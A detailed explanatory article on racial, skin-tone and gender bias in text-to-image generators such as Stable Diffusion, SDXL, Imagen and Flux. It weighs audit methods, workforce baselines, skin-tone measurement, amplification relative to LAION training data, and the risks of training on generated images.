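No official table gives the skin tone of American workers, so Bloomberg's reporters compared the skin tones they measured in the images with data on workers' race. They reported that 70% of the generated fast-food workers had darker skin, "even though 70% of fast-food workers in the US are White". A reader could easily conclude that the model had roughly reversed the real proportions, with a gap of about 40 points.

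Skin tone and race differ anyway, and the way the BLS counts Hispanic workers complicates the comparison further. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains that Hispanic people may be of any race, and that most BLS tables include them in the white, Black and Asian groups as well as showing them separately. The groups therefore overlap. For fast-food and counter workers in 2025, the four percentages add up to 121%. (An auditor can't put such figures into the TVD formula, which needs every person to be in exactly one group.)

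Most Hispanic workers count as white in these tables. The share was 89% across the labour force (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2020). Many of these workers may have skin that Bloomberg's method would classify as darker.

In the 2021 table, 75.2% of fast-food and counter workers are white and 23.3% are Hispanic. If 89% of those Hispanic workers are also counted as white, they account for about 21 of the 75.2 percentage points, which leaves about 54% of workers who are white and not Hispanic. The same calculation for 2025 gives 49%. In National Restaurant Association figures, which list Hispanic workers separately, 49.4% of food preparation and counter workers were white in 2023.

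A third count, Data USA's *Fast food and counter workers*, puts the white share at 60.3% in 2023 and lists 13.3% of workers under two or more races. The white share of these workers therefore ranges from about half to three quarters, depending on the definition.

If every fast-food worker outside the non-Hispanic white group had darker skin, the restaurant association's figures would put the darker-skinned share of the workforce at about 51%. This is the least favourable assumption for Bloomberg's claim, and the resulting share is surely too high, since many Hispanic and Asian people have light skin. The share in the images was 70%, about 19 points higher. The images were therefore probably darker than the workforce, but by much less than the comparison of 70% with 70% suggests.

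Lighting adds some uncertainty to that remainder, since the same face will measure darker in a dim kitchen than in a bright office.

The overlap has the opposite effect when an audit claims that the images are too white. Counting Hispanic workers as white raises the white share of the baseline, so the gap looks smaller than it would with a separate Hispanic category. In the 2021 table, 54.7% of software developers are white. Counting Hispanic workers separately would lower that figure by about five points and widen the gap with Stable Diffusion's 99%.

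The comparison of chefs and cooks by Bianchi and colleagues depends on cooks being the whiter group in reality. In the 2021 table, 72.9% of cooks and 63.0% of chefs are white, but 35.9% of cooks are Hispanic, compared with 23.0% of chefs. When the National Restaurant Association counts Hispanic workers separately, 38.2% of cooks and 34.0% of chefs are white. Cooks are still the whiter group, but the difference shrinks from ten points to about four. Images in which most chefs were white and most cooks weren't would still be a poor match for two nearly equal groups.

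### Which claims of amplification hold up?

A claim is safest if it holds against the baseline least favourable to it. The table shows the results of that test for some of the main findings.

| Finding | Share in images | Least favourable baseline | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among judges, Stable Diffusion | 3% | 34%, Bloomberg's figure | −31 points |
| Women among doctors, Stable Diffusion | 7% | 26%, surgeons in 2025 | −19 points |
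| Women among engineers, Stable Diffusion | 0.3% | 7%, electrical and electronics engineers in 2021 | −7 points |
| White people among software developers, Stable Diffusion | 99% | 55%, 2021 table | +44 points |
| Men in male-associated jobs, 13 models | 93.0% | 84.5%, worldwide | +8.5 points |
| Darker skin among fast-food workers, Stable Diffusion | 70% | about 51%, upper estimate | +19 points |

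The results for women in well-paid jobs are the most reliable because reporters labelled those images by eye, which rules out classifier errors. Engineers have the smallest gap in the table, but even at 7% women, a set of 300 images should show about 21 women, and this one showed one.

The finding about software developers depends on CLIP's labels. If the generated developers had matched the workforce, CLIP must have labelled nearly every non-white developer as white. That seems unlikely, because it labelled most of the cooks from the same generator as non-white.

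Claims of amplification are much weaker for jobs that women dominate. The 13 models Contreras tested drew slightly fewer women in these jobs than the workforce has. Bianchi and colleagues reported all-female sets of images for nurses and housekeepers, but the gap from the workforce can't exceed about 13 percentage points, and DeepFace's labels give a gap in the opposite direction for nurses. Housekeepers are the best-supported case because Bloomberg's hand-labelled images show the same skew.

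*Newer Is Not Fairer* combines male-dominated and female-dominated jobs in its headline average, a shortfall of 20 to 31 points for women. Most of that comes from jobs such as hair stylist and social worker, where women are the majority and a shortfall isn't an amplification. For the ten male-dominated jobs alone, the paper's averages imply a shortfall of 13 to 17 points. Women hold only about 20% of those jobs in the paper's baseline, so they make up just 3% to 7% of the people in the images. Even if DeepFace missed half the women, their true share would be about 7% to 13%, still well below the baseline.

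## Do race and skin tone follow the status of the job?

In Stable Diffusion and models built from it, race and skin tone follow job status on average. These models draw janitors and security guards with darker skin than doctors and accountants, which is consistent with what Bloomberg's reporters found for their 14 jobs. But many individual jobs don't follow this pattern. In some tests, prompts about crime and poverty produce the darkest faces, while faces for ordinary low-paid jobs have skin tones similar to those for well-paid ones. There is less evidence about newer generators.

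### From a face to a skin tone

Most audits measure skin tone with software, which works in three steps:

1. Find the skin. A neural network marks the pixels that show skin and leaves out eyes, hair and clothes.
2. Average the colour. The program converts the pixels to CIELAB, a colour system that follows human vision more closely than the red, green and blue values in an image file. L* gives the lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two numbers, a* and b*, run from green to red and from blue to yellow.
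3. Keep L* as the result, or match the colour to a type on a skin-tone scale.

To get a Fitzpatrick type, many audits first calculate the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Lighter skin has a larger angle. Fixed cut-offs divide the angles into six groups (*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, 2025). In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) say that angles above 28° correspond to types I to III and smaller angles to types IV to VI, but warn that these types agree poorly with experts' ratings.

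The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to record how skin responds to ultraviolet light, not to describe its colour. It runs from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. The first version had four types, all for white people, and the later version added only two to cover all brown and black skin.

This coarseness can hide large differences. Among faces labelled Black, Mucher and colleagues measured an average L* of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in Google's Imagen 4 Fast. Both averages fall on the dark side of the 28° line, so an audit that only splits faces into lighter and darker would put them in the same group. The ten-tone Monk scale distinguishes more shades of dark skin, but Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring tones hard to tell apart by colour sampling and kept L* instead.

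All these methods measure what Thong and colleagues call apparent skin colour, which depends on the light as well as the skin. A face with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 has an angle of about 40° and counts as light. If shade lowers its L* to 55, the angle drops to about 16° and the same face counts as dark. Lighting that varies with the job could create a gap in measured skin tone between jobs even if the people had the same skin.

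Auditors try to control lighting through the prompt. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt, but they acknowledge that the model might still light some groups differently. Image style also affects measured skin tone, since a cartoon face can be any colour. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) asked for a receptionist and at first got mostly clip art, which they had to remove before measuring.

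The choice of method can also change the result. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) cites a comparison in which four ways of estimating skin colour from close-up medical images gave substantially different results. Comparisons between groups of images seem to depend less on the method than absolute values do. For instance, Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that the people in Gemini's images were darker than those in GPT Image's on two different scales.

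### Who appears when the prompt names no job

A light-skinned lawyer means little if the generator draws light-skinned people whatever the prompt. It helps to know the default first.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images of "a front-facing photo of a person". They did the same for 135 other prompts that added a gender, a continent or a country. For each of the other prompts, they used CLIP to compare every image with every image for "a person", and averaged the 2,500 similarity scores.

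The default person looked most like "a person from Europe" (0.71) and "a person from North America" (0.68), and much less like a person from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41). The scores for "a man" (0.64) and "a woman" (0.59) were closer together, while "a person of nonbinary gender" scored 0.41. The model also had a default within continents. Its "person from Oceania" looked much more like an Australian (0.77) than like someone from Papua New Guinea (0.31).

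These scores measure resemblance, so they can't be read as shares of the images. CLIP may also respond to clothes and backgrounds. But Ghosh and Caliskan compared pairs of images by eye as well, and their judgements matched the scores closely.

They also noticed that the model blacked out some of its own images as unsafe, and ran a detector for sexualised content to find out why. They had not asked for sexual content in any prompt, but the detector gave images of Venezuelan women an average probability of 0.77 of being sexualised, compared with 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women.

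In a larger audit, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki counted people instead. They generated 10,000 images with SDXL from the prompt "a photo of a person". Their classifier labelled 47% of the people white, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and it labelled 65% of them men. These figures contradict the paper's later description of the vast majority of SDXL's faces as white men, because fewer than half the people were labelled white.

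Newer models also show a Western default, and it extends beyond faces. Jean Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, tested five newer open models with prompts about people, food, buildings and other subjects in six countries. When the prompt named no country, the images most resembled those from prompts that named the United States.

### Prestige and individual jobs

Bloomberg's list had no jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Nizam and Davis (2026) included the middle in *Who Defines Fairness?*, which covered 30 jobs, ten each of high, moderate and low prestige. They checked the groups against an international prestige scale, on which doctors score 78 and janitors 15. For each job they generated 50 headshots with Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic model from the Stable Diffusion family.

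The two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types made up under 2% of the images for high-prestige jobs, 18% for moderate ones and over 48% for low ones. Each group had 500 images, so differences this large can't be due to chance.

Lighting might explain a small part of the difference. The low-prestige list includes farm workers, landscapers and construction workers, who work outdoors, while the high-prestige list has almost no outdoor jobs. But the gap between 2% and 48% seems too large for lighting to explain most of it, especially in headshots.

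Nizam and Davis report the same direction for SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2. Their scores for how far each model departs from an even mix of skin tones are hard to rely on, because at least one doesn't match the paper's own data. In Realistic Vision's images for high-prestige jobs, the second-lightest skin type made up 69% and the two darkest types under 2%. By the paper's formula, those shares imply a score of at least 0.22, but its table gives 0.179.

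Race labels provide a check on the skin tone results and depend less on lighting. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 SDXL images for each of 32 jobs and sorted the faces into six racial groups. The table compares some of the results with those for the default person.

| Prompt | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | 82% | 5% |
| Accountant | 81% | 3% |
| Secretary | 78% | 9% |
| Doctor | 62% | 6% |
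| Lawyer | 56% | 21% |
| Professor | 52% | 10% |
| "A person" | 47% | 33% |
| Firefighter | 41% | 50% |
| Janitor | 32% | 53% |
| Computer engineer | 28% | 17% |
| Cleaner | 14% | 54% |
| Security guard | 7% | 88% |

SDXL depicts doctors, professors and accountants as Black far less often than it does a person whose job isn't specified, and janitors, cleaners and security guards far more often. This comparison is approximate because the job prompts also asked for a sharp close-up. White people were the largest group in 24 of the 32 jobs.

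But prestige doesn't predict the order very well. Salespeople and secretaries were white more often than lawyers and professors. Computer engineers were white less often than janitors, because the classifier labelled a quarter of them Indian and a fifth Middle Eastern. Sushi chefs were 92% Asian. At least half of the firefighters, soldiers and musicians were Black, though these jobs all have higher standing than cleaning.

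SDXL seems to have learned a separate picture for each job, shaped by status among other things. Some pictures reflect an ethnic association with the work itself, as with sushi chefs. Race and skin tone will therefore change sharply with status if the low-status jobs on a list are cleaners and security guards, but hardly at all if they are secretaries and salespeople.

### Crime, poverty and manual work

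The *GLEaN* result often sounds stronger than its data allow. Ding and colleagues wanted to show bias to people who don't read statistics. They used SDXL to generate many images for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", discarded faces that weren't looking forward, and lined up the rest by the eyes. For each prompt, they took the median colour of each pixel across the remaining images to make one composite portrait, then matched its skin to the nearest of the ten Monk tones.

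They sorted the 40 prompts into five groups and found that a prompt's group explained 59% of the variation in skin tone. The next table shows averages of the tones they published for each portrait. Higher numbers mean darker skin.

| Group | Examples | Portraits | Average Monk tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | judge, banker, nurse | 17 | 5.9 |
| Blue-collar | janitor, farmer, cab driver | 6 | 6.5 |
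| Benevolent | volunteer, pastor, activist | 5 | 6.6 |
| Marginalised | refugee, orphan, homeless person | 6 | 7.8 |
| Criminal | felon, prisoner, drug dealer | 6 | 8.2 |

Most of the variation comes from the last two groups, which contain no jobs in the usual sense. Four of the six blue-collar portraits (the construction worker, farmer, janitor and security guard) have tone 6, the same as the judge, the lawyer and the banker. In a simple analysis of variance on the published tones, group explains 64% of the variation across all five groups, close to the paper's 59%, but about 15% across the white-collar and blue-collar portraits alone. The paper's figure is therefore good evidence that SDXL links dark skin with crime and marginal status, but weak evidence that skin tone follows the status of a job.

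Forty portraits is also a small sample, since each prompt counts once however many images it produced. And the median hides the less common skin tones within a prompt. If 55% of the faces for a prompt are light and 45% are dark, the composite can look nearly as light as one made from 95% light faces. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The portraits are probably darker overall than the people they depict. The lawyer's skin tone is 6 out of 10, although AlDahoul and colleagues labelled most of SDXL's lawyers white. The portraits are therefore informative only when compared with each other.

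In one case, the portraits conflict with the race labels. SDXL's security guards were 88% Black in the larger audit, yet the guard's portrait is no darker than the judge's. Using the median can't explain this, because a set of mostly dark faces has a dark median. The difference in settings may explain it. Ding and colleagues used a short prompt and a guidance scale of 8, while AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a "closeup headshot" at a guidance scale of 5 and added a list of styles to avoid.

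Ding and colleagues also found that emotion-recognition software rated the darker portraits as angrier. The prisoner and the felon were among the darkest portraits and had the highest anger scores, so the prompts could have caused both the darker faces and the higher scores. Comparing light and dark faces generated from the same prompt would show whether skin tone is related to the anger scores independently of the prompt.

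Wilson and colleagues found a similar split between work and poverty. They generated 50 images for each of 93 stigmatised identities, from "has psoriasis" to "is homeless", and measured L*. SDXL's images of a person with no stated stigma had an average L* of 58.3, while those of people who were "working class or poor" were darker, at 38.1. But prompts about work, such as "working in a manual industry" and "working in a service industry", averaged 59.6, slightly lighter than the images with no stated stigma.

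Prompts about stigmatised identities didn't produce much darker faces overall either. The skin tone of the faces averaged 57.4, including those from prompts that named an ethnicity, which were the darkest after those from prompts about poverty.

The wording of a prompt about poverty may greatly affect the race or skin tone of the people depicted. In the SDXL audit by AlDahoul and colleagues, most of the people generated for both "poor" and "criminal" were Black. Nizam and Davis, who used softer phrases such as "someone struggling financially", report in an appendix that lighter skin dominated. They also softened their prompts about crime, to "a person suspected of a crime", but those still produced mostly darker faces.

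### Three newer generators

Mucher and colleagues based their design on American anti-discrimination law, where courts accept patterns tied to names, neighbourhoods and jobs as evidence of racial bias. They wrote 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Chen", with 50 each for occupations, places and surnames. They ran each prompt 100 times on Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. They then used Gemini to label the images by race and compared each race's share with US Census data.

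All three generators drew too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme, with 172 faces labelled Black, or about 1% of its 15,000 images. For prompts where the Black share in the Census is above 5%, it never reached that share. Its largest shortfalls were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black.

The choice of prompts makes some shortfall likely. The team picked the jobs, places and surnames with the highest shares of each racial group, so a generator that drew the same racial mix for every prompt would draw too few Black people for the jobs, places and surnames with many Black people. But it would also draw too many for the other prompts, and Imagen's 1% is far too low for that explanation.

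Imagen and Flux drew too many white people, and Imagen exceeded their Census share in occupations by 20%. Stable Diffusion drew too few, mainly because it drew so many Asian people. It overrepresented Asian people among chief executives and actors and underrepresented them among nail technicians. This is the opposite of the usual claim that generators underrepresent people of color in high-status jobs and overrepresent them in low-status ones.

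Total variation distance, the overall gap in racial makeup between the images and the Census, averaged 0.31 for both Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. Although Stable Diffusion was furthest from the Census on race, its images had the darkest skin on average and the widest range of tones. Imagen's had the lightest and most uniform skin. Its small number of Black people only partly explains the lighter average, because its Hispanic and Asian people were also lighter than those of the other two models.

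In the audit's one direct test of skin tone against pay, the team compared the average L* of the faces labelled Black in Flux's images of each job with that job's median earnings. They found no statistically significant link between lighter skin and higher pay.

This is consistent with a link across all images, because a generator can tie skin tone to status by changing how often each race appears in a job. Suppose it draws 5% of lawyers and 50% of janitors as Black, and always gives Black faces an L* of 45 and other faces an L* of 65. The lawyers then average 64 and the janitors 55. Among the Black faces alone, both jobs average 45, so skin tone doesn't vary with status.

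The test covers only whether Flux gives Black people lighter skin in better-paid jobs. Even on that question, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect, because there are at most 50 jobs to compare and a job's average skin tone is unreliable if Flux rarely draws a Black person in it. The team also noticed lighter skin in jobs that people associate with women, including nail technician and nursing assistant. Those jobs pay little, so they could hide a link between pay and skin tone in the other jobs.

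Naming a job in the prompt may affect the skin tone of Black people in these images. In another comparison, faces labelled Black tended to be lighter when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or a surname, most noticeably in Flux.

### How alike the faces in a group look

A generator can depict a group often and still give its members nearly the same face. To measure this, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 SDXL images for each of six races. They used a face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar each face was to all the others of its race, with 1 meaning identical.

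White faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least. The average similarity was 0.61 among Middle Eastern faces and 0.54 among Latino faces. In the samples the researchers looked at, the Middle Eastern men all had beards and brown skin, and the women all seemed to wear traditional clothes.

Mucher and colleagues used a slightly different measure, which allows for the fact that all the faces from one generator may look alike:

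homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

Black faces had the largest gap in all three generators. It reached 0.110 in Flux, which otherwise drew the most varied faces. In Stable Diffusion, Asian faces were more varied than White faces, with a gap of 0.065 compared with 0.107.

The network that measures similarity could create some of this difference. If it was trained mostly on photographs of white people, it may be worse at telling apart faces from other groups, and even real faces from those groups would then score as too similar. But that can't fully explain the difference in SDXL. When AlDahoul and colleagues retrained SDXL on more varied photographs, the similarity of its Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41 on the same kind of measurement.

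Small numbers are a bigger problem for Imagen. Only 40 of its faces were in the darkest group (L* below 40). Their average similarity was 0.405, compared with 0.183 for faces with an L* between 40 and 55. If most of them came from the same few prompts, that would partly explain the resemblance.

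## Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Early versions of Stable Diffusion probably exaggerate the gender skew in their training images only slightly. The exaggeration looks much larger in a simple count, mainly because training captions differ from audit prompts.

Most audits compare generated images with real workers. If the generated images show too few women, the training images may already have shown too few, or the model may have turned a moderate skew in them into a larger one. Only the second is amplification, and detecting it requires counting the people in the training images. Researchers can do this for Stable Diffusion because LAION, the dataset it was trained on, is public.

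### Counting the people in LAION

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar made that count for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), which they presented in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their comparison of the count with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 had four steps.

1. Generate images. They put each occupation into four prompts: "A photo of the face of a…", "A portrait photo of a…", "A photo of a… smiling" and "A photo of a… at work". With 500 images per occupation and prompt, that makes 124,000 images for each version.
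2. Find training images. They searched LAION's English captions for the name of the occupation and drew 500 matching images at random.
3. Label gender. They kept images with a single face and had CLIP label it, discarding any label with a probability below 90%. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with their majority on 98%.
4. Compare the two sets, using this formula:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

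Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive A means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated images, A is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5, which looks like considerable amplification. The table shows four of the jobs for version 1.4, with workforce figures from Bloomberg, Luccioni and colleagues, and the BLS.

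| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in training images | Women in generated images, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 14% | 20.6% | 0% to 2.6% |
| Doctor | 39% | 40.8% | 3.8% to 57.6% |
| Chief executive | 29% | 15.0% | 1.8% to 11.9% |
| Nurse | 87% | 88.8% | 100% |

Nicoletti had suggested that the internet is more skewed than the real world. That fits the training images of chief executives, but those of engineers and doctors show at least as large a share of women as the American workforce does. So for engineers, a simple shortage of women in the training images can't explain the shortage in the generated ones.

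### Captions mention gender when it is unexpected

The prompts in the audit never mention gender, but 59.5% of the training captions do, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a name. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women reveal the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Caption writers tend to state what a reader wouldn't assume. Across all the occupations, captions mention women more often where women are rarer (a correlation of −0.458).

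In male-dominated jobs, leaving out the captions that mention gender therefore removes a larger share of the women than of the men. Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 in every 1,000. If leaving out those captions removes 68% of the women and 30% of the 824 men, 56 women and 577 men remain, and the share of women falls to about 9%.

Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with engineers. In their example, women make up 40% of the images whose captions mention gender and 10% of the others, for 25% overall. If the model generates 10% women, A is 15 points against all the training images but 0 against those whose captions mention no gender. (These numbers seem to be simplified for the illustration, since the paper's own tables give the lower percentages shown above.)

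A model can learn from captions like these that an "engineer" whose gender isn't stated is nearly always a man. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" then triggers that association.

Prompts and captions can also differ in meaning. The training captions for "president" cover the heads of companies, a business association and a basketball team's operations, while the prompt tends to produce a head of state. To find better matches, the researchers used a language model to turn every caption and prompt into an embedding, then kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The average similarity between prompts and captions rose from 0.385 to 0.704, and the training images for "president" became mostly portraits of world leaders.

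The apparent amplification shrank as the captions became more like the prompts:

| Training images in the comparison | Average A, version 1.4 | Average A, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that mention no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions that mention no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

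The researchers then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten images for each. Average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This slightly understates how much the model adds by itself, because most of the captions mention a gender and the model followed such instructions 98.4% of the time. The average for captions that mention no gender, 2.05 points, is the better estimate.

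### What the average leaves out

Some amplification remains after the matching. With the most similar captions that mention no gender, amplification in version 1.4 fell to 1.11 points for the "face" prompt, too little to distinguish from zero, but was still 8.72 points for the "portrait" prompt. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that further mismatches they didn't capture explain what remains, but they can't rule out that the model is responsible for part of it.

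The average also excludes any occupation whose majority switches from one gender to the other. The published percentages show how much this matters. With the "face" prompt in version 1.4, 41 of the 62 occupations became more lopsided in the same direction, seven became less lopsided, and 14 switched. Women were 65.2% of supervisors in the training images and 18.3% in the generated ones. Surgeons went the other way, from 30.2% women to 82.5%. (Caps and masks hide many of the usual cues to a surgeon's gender, so that last figure deserves some suspicion.)

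Excluding these jobs fits the definition, since a reversal isn't an exaggeration, but it removes the cases that least resemble amplification. If all 62 occupations stay in and a shift away from the training majority counts as negative, the average for this prompt falls from 10.24 points to about 1, before any caption matching. The model made large errors in both directions, and for most jobs they happened to favour the majority.

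The study covers only gender, with two categories, and only English captions. It does not show whether the model exaggerates racial imbalances in its training images.

A better match between captions and prompts also does not change what users see. Someone who types "engineer" still gets almost only men. But the result suggests that the way people write captions is part of the cause of the amplification. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which they think may reduce it.

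### The same job in different words

The four prompts gave contradictory results for attorneys. Women make up 29.2% of the attorneys in the training images, and the table compares that figure with the share of women in the images from version 1.4.

| Prompt | Women in generated images | A |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of an attorney" | 42.8% | −13.6 |
| "A portrait photo of an attorney" | 9.4% | +19.8 |
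| "A photo of an attorney smiling" | 43.1% | −13.9 |
| "A photo of an attorney at work" | 65.1% | Excluded (majority switches) |

Whether an audit finds amplification depends on the wording of the prompt. For attorneys, a request for portraits would show strong amplification, a request for faces would show the opposite, and a request for attorneys at work would produce mostly women. With up to 500 images per prompt, these differences are too large to be due to chance. The share of women varied even more for physicians, from 2.0% in portraits to 59.3% at work.

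Including the word "portrait" in prompts produced a higher share of men in the images for many professions, and nobody has established why. One guess is that captions with this word often describe official pictures of office-holders. Luccioni and colleagues began every prompt in their large audit with "Photo portrait of a…", so the word may explain some of the male majority they found in Stable Diffusion's images.

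For some jobs, changing the prompt's wording hardly changes the results. All four prompts for "nurse", including the one for a nurse at work, produced 100% women in both versions. Bianchi and colleagues also found only women, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 35% men among the nurses from version 1.5. Neither the version nor the presence of a workplace now looks like a good explanation for this difference, which makes errors by DeepFace more likely. However, CLIP labelled the images in both studies that found only women, so a check by eye would still be worthwhile.

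Words unrelated to a job can also affect the gender of the people shown. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for prompts that don't mention gender but still produce images skewed towards one gender. When the prompt described a person playing music, the people shown were mostly male. In other prompts, "pink", "child" and reading skewed the images towards women, while the place mentioned in the prompt made no difference.

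### Where the skew comes from

The training data is the best-supported cause. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in an early, smaller LAION collection. The classifiers labeled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the team then compared the share of women in the matching training images with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

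The correlation was 0.80, so a linear prediction from the training images accounts for about 64% of the variation in the generated ones. The true correlation may be slightly higher, because these versions were trained on a larger LAION collection than the one the team labelled.

A good straight-line fit doesn't rule out amplification. If a model produced 30% women where the training data had 40%, and 10% where the data had 30%, the data would predict its output perfectly even though the model had doubled every imbalance. The finding shows that the data largely determines which words lean male or female, but it doesn't show whether the model leans further than the data.

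LAION also contains the link between race and crime that appears in many audits. Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions included any of 63 crime-related words. People labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the whole collection, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as common, while white people were 22% less common. The team couldn't establish how strongly such patterns carry over into generated images, because too few captions paired the words they tested with people who weren't white.

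The denoising method seems to add little bias. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on celebrity photographs and clothing pictures, without text or guidance. For the celebrity faces, the frequency of clear-cut attributes such as "male" shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points between the training data and the generated images. Attributes that vary by degree, such as "young" and "smiling", shifted by 3.25 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of that difference to the classifier, because many faces fall close to its dividing line, where a tiny change can flip the label.

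These are narrow collections, so the result may not hold for a model trained on billions of web images. Other types of generator can exaggerate their training data far more. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020) tested two GANs, an older kind of image generator, on a set of faces that was 24% non-white. Non-white faces made up 1.33% of one GAN's output and 11.33% of the other's.

The text encoder's contribution is harder to assess because the early versions of Stable Diffusion use OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. Seshadri and colleagues therefore couldn't separate it from the rest of the model's. Wu and colleagues found a slight male bias in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Girrbach and colleagues studied CLIP models trained on LAION and found that their associations follow the gender mix of that data about as closely as Stable Diffusion's images do.

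The evidence about guidance is stronger, because researchers can change that setting and keep everything else the same. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained models on images with a known skew, such as handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own background colour. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, a model could pair digits with their usual colours less often than its training data did, but with strong guidance the same model amplified the skew.

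Changing only the number of steps had a smaller effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where between 94.9% and 98.7% of the generated lawyers were men. Roos and colleagues think that using few steps makes the calculations rougher, so the model sometimes produces rarer images instead of the most common kind.

Guidance accounts for only part of the imbalance. Kim and colleagues adjusted the empty prompt in FLUX.2 so that the share of women varied about half as much between guidance settings. At the worst setting, the average distance from an even split fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell only from 32.5 to 30.8. Eliminating the variation completely might reduce the imbalance further, but a large imbalance would probably remain.

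Guidance may amplify skews, yet Stable Diffusion added little when Seshadri and colleagues gave it training captions. This is possibly because guidance strengthens whatever skew each prompt has, and detailed captions skew in different directions, so much of the effect cancels out. Suppose guidance squares the odds. A single prompt that would give 30% women then gives about 16%. If three quarters of a set of captions would each give 10% women and the rest 90%, the set also averages 30%, but squaring the odds for each caption lowers that average only to about 26%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

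Data filtering is a plausible reason for Stable Diffusion to exaggerate its training data, but there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI's researchers found that DALL-E 2 generated women less often after they filtered sexual content out of its training data, and Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had removed pornography from LAION before training. No published count compares Stable Diffusion's images with and without that filter.

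Other filters could matter too. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) points out that the makers of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, dropped anything named fewer than 100 times, which may have removed content about minority groups. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than 1.4 on a subset of LAION chosen for image quality, and its amplification was slightly lower. This is weak evidence that the quality filter doesn't make amplification much worse.

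### Training on generated images

Nicoletti and Bass worried that each new model might be more biased than the last when generated pictures end up on the web and become training data. They called this a "snowball effect".

When models are trained on earlier models' images, the skew can grow, depending on how much each model amplifies it and how much real data remains in the training set. Suppose women appear in 30% of the real images for a job, and every model generates ten percentage points fewer women than its training data contains. If each new model is trained only on the previous one's images, women disappear after three rounds. If half the training images stay real, the decline levels off at 20% women in the training data and 10% in the generated images. If the models don't amplify the skew, the share of women stays at 30%.

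Theory supports this view. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that such loops are more stable when a model reproduces the proportions in its training data and when people keep supplying fresh examples. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) briefly reviews experiments with image generators and cites a result in which the ratio of real to synthetic images in each round determines the long-term outcome.

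Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the images in CC3M with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from the original captions. They then trained a CLIP model on each version of the dataset and measured, among other things, how well it found pictures of different groups. As the share of generated images grew, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results showed no clear trend.

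They repeated the exercise with a smaller collection and two captioning programs. This time, gender bias showed no clear trend. In one program, a score for skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 with real images to 3.1 with only generated ones.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The real images were already badly skewed, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in a labelled part of CC3M, so the generated images had less room to add to the skew. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces in groups, which left less gender and age information to learn from. Better generators won't blur faces, so this protection may not last.

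The experiment is only partly reassuring about the snowball effect. Chen and colleagues trained models that recognise and describe pictures, whereas Bloomberg's concern was about models that generate them. They also used the original captions as prompts, a condition in which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. Pictures that people make from short prompts and post online could have a stronger effect.

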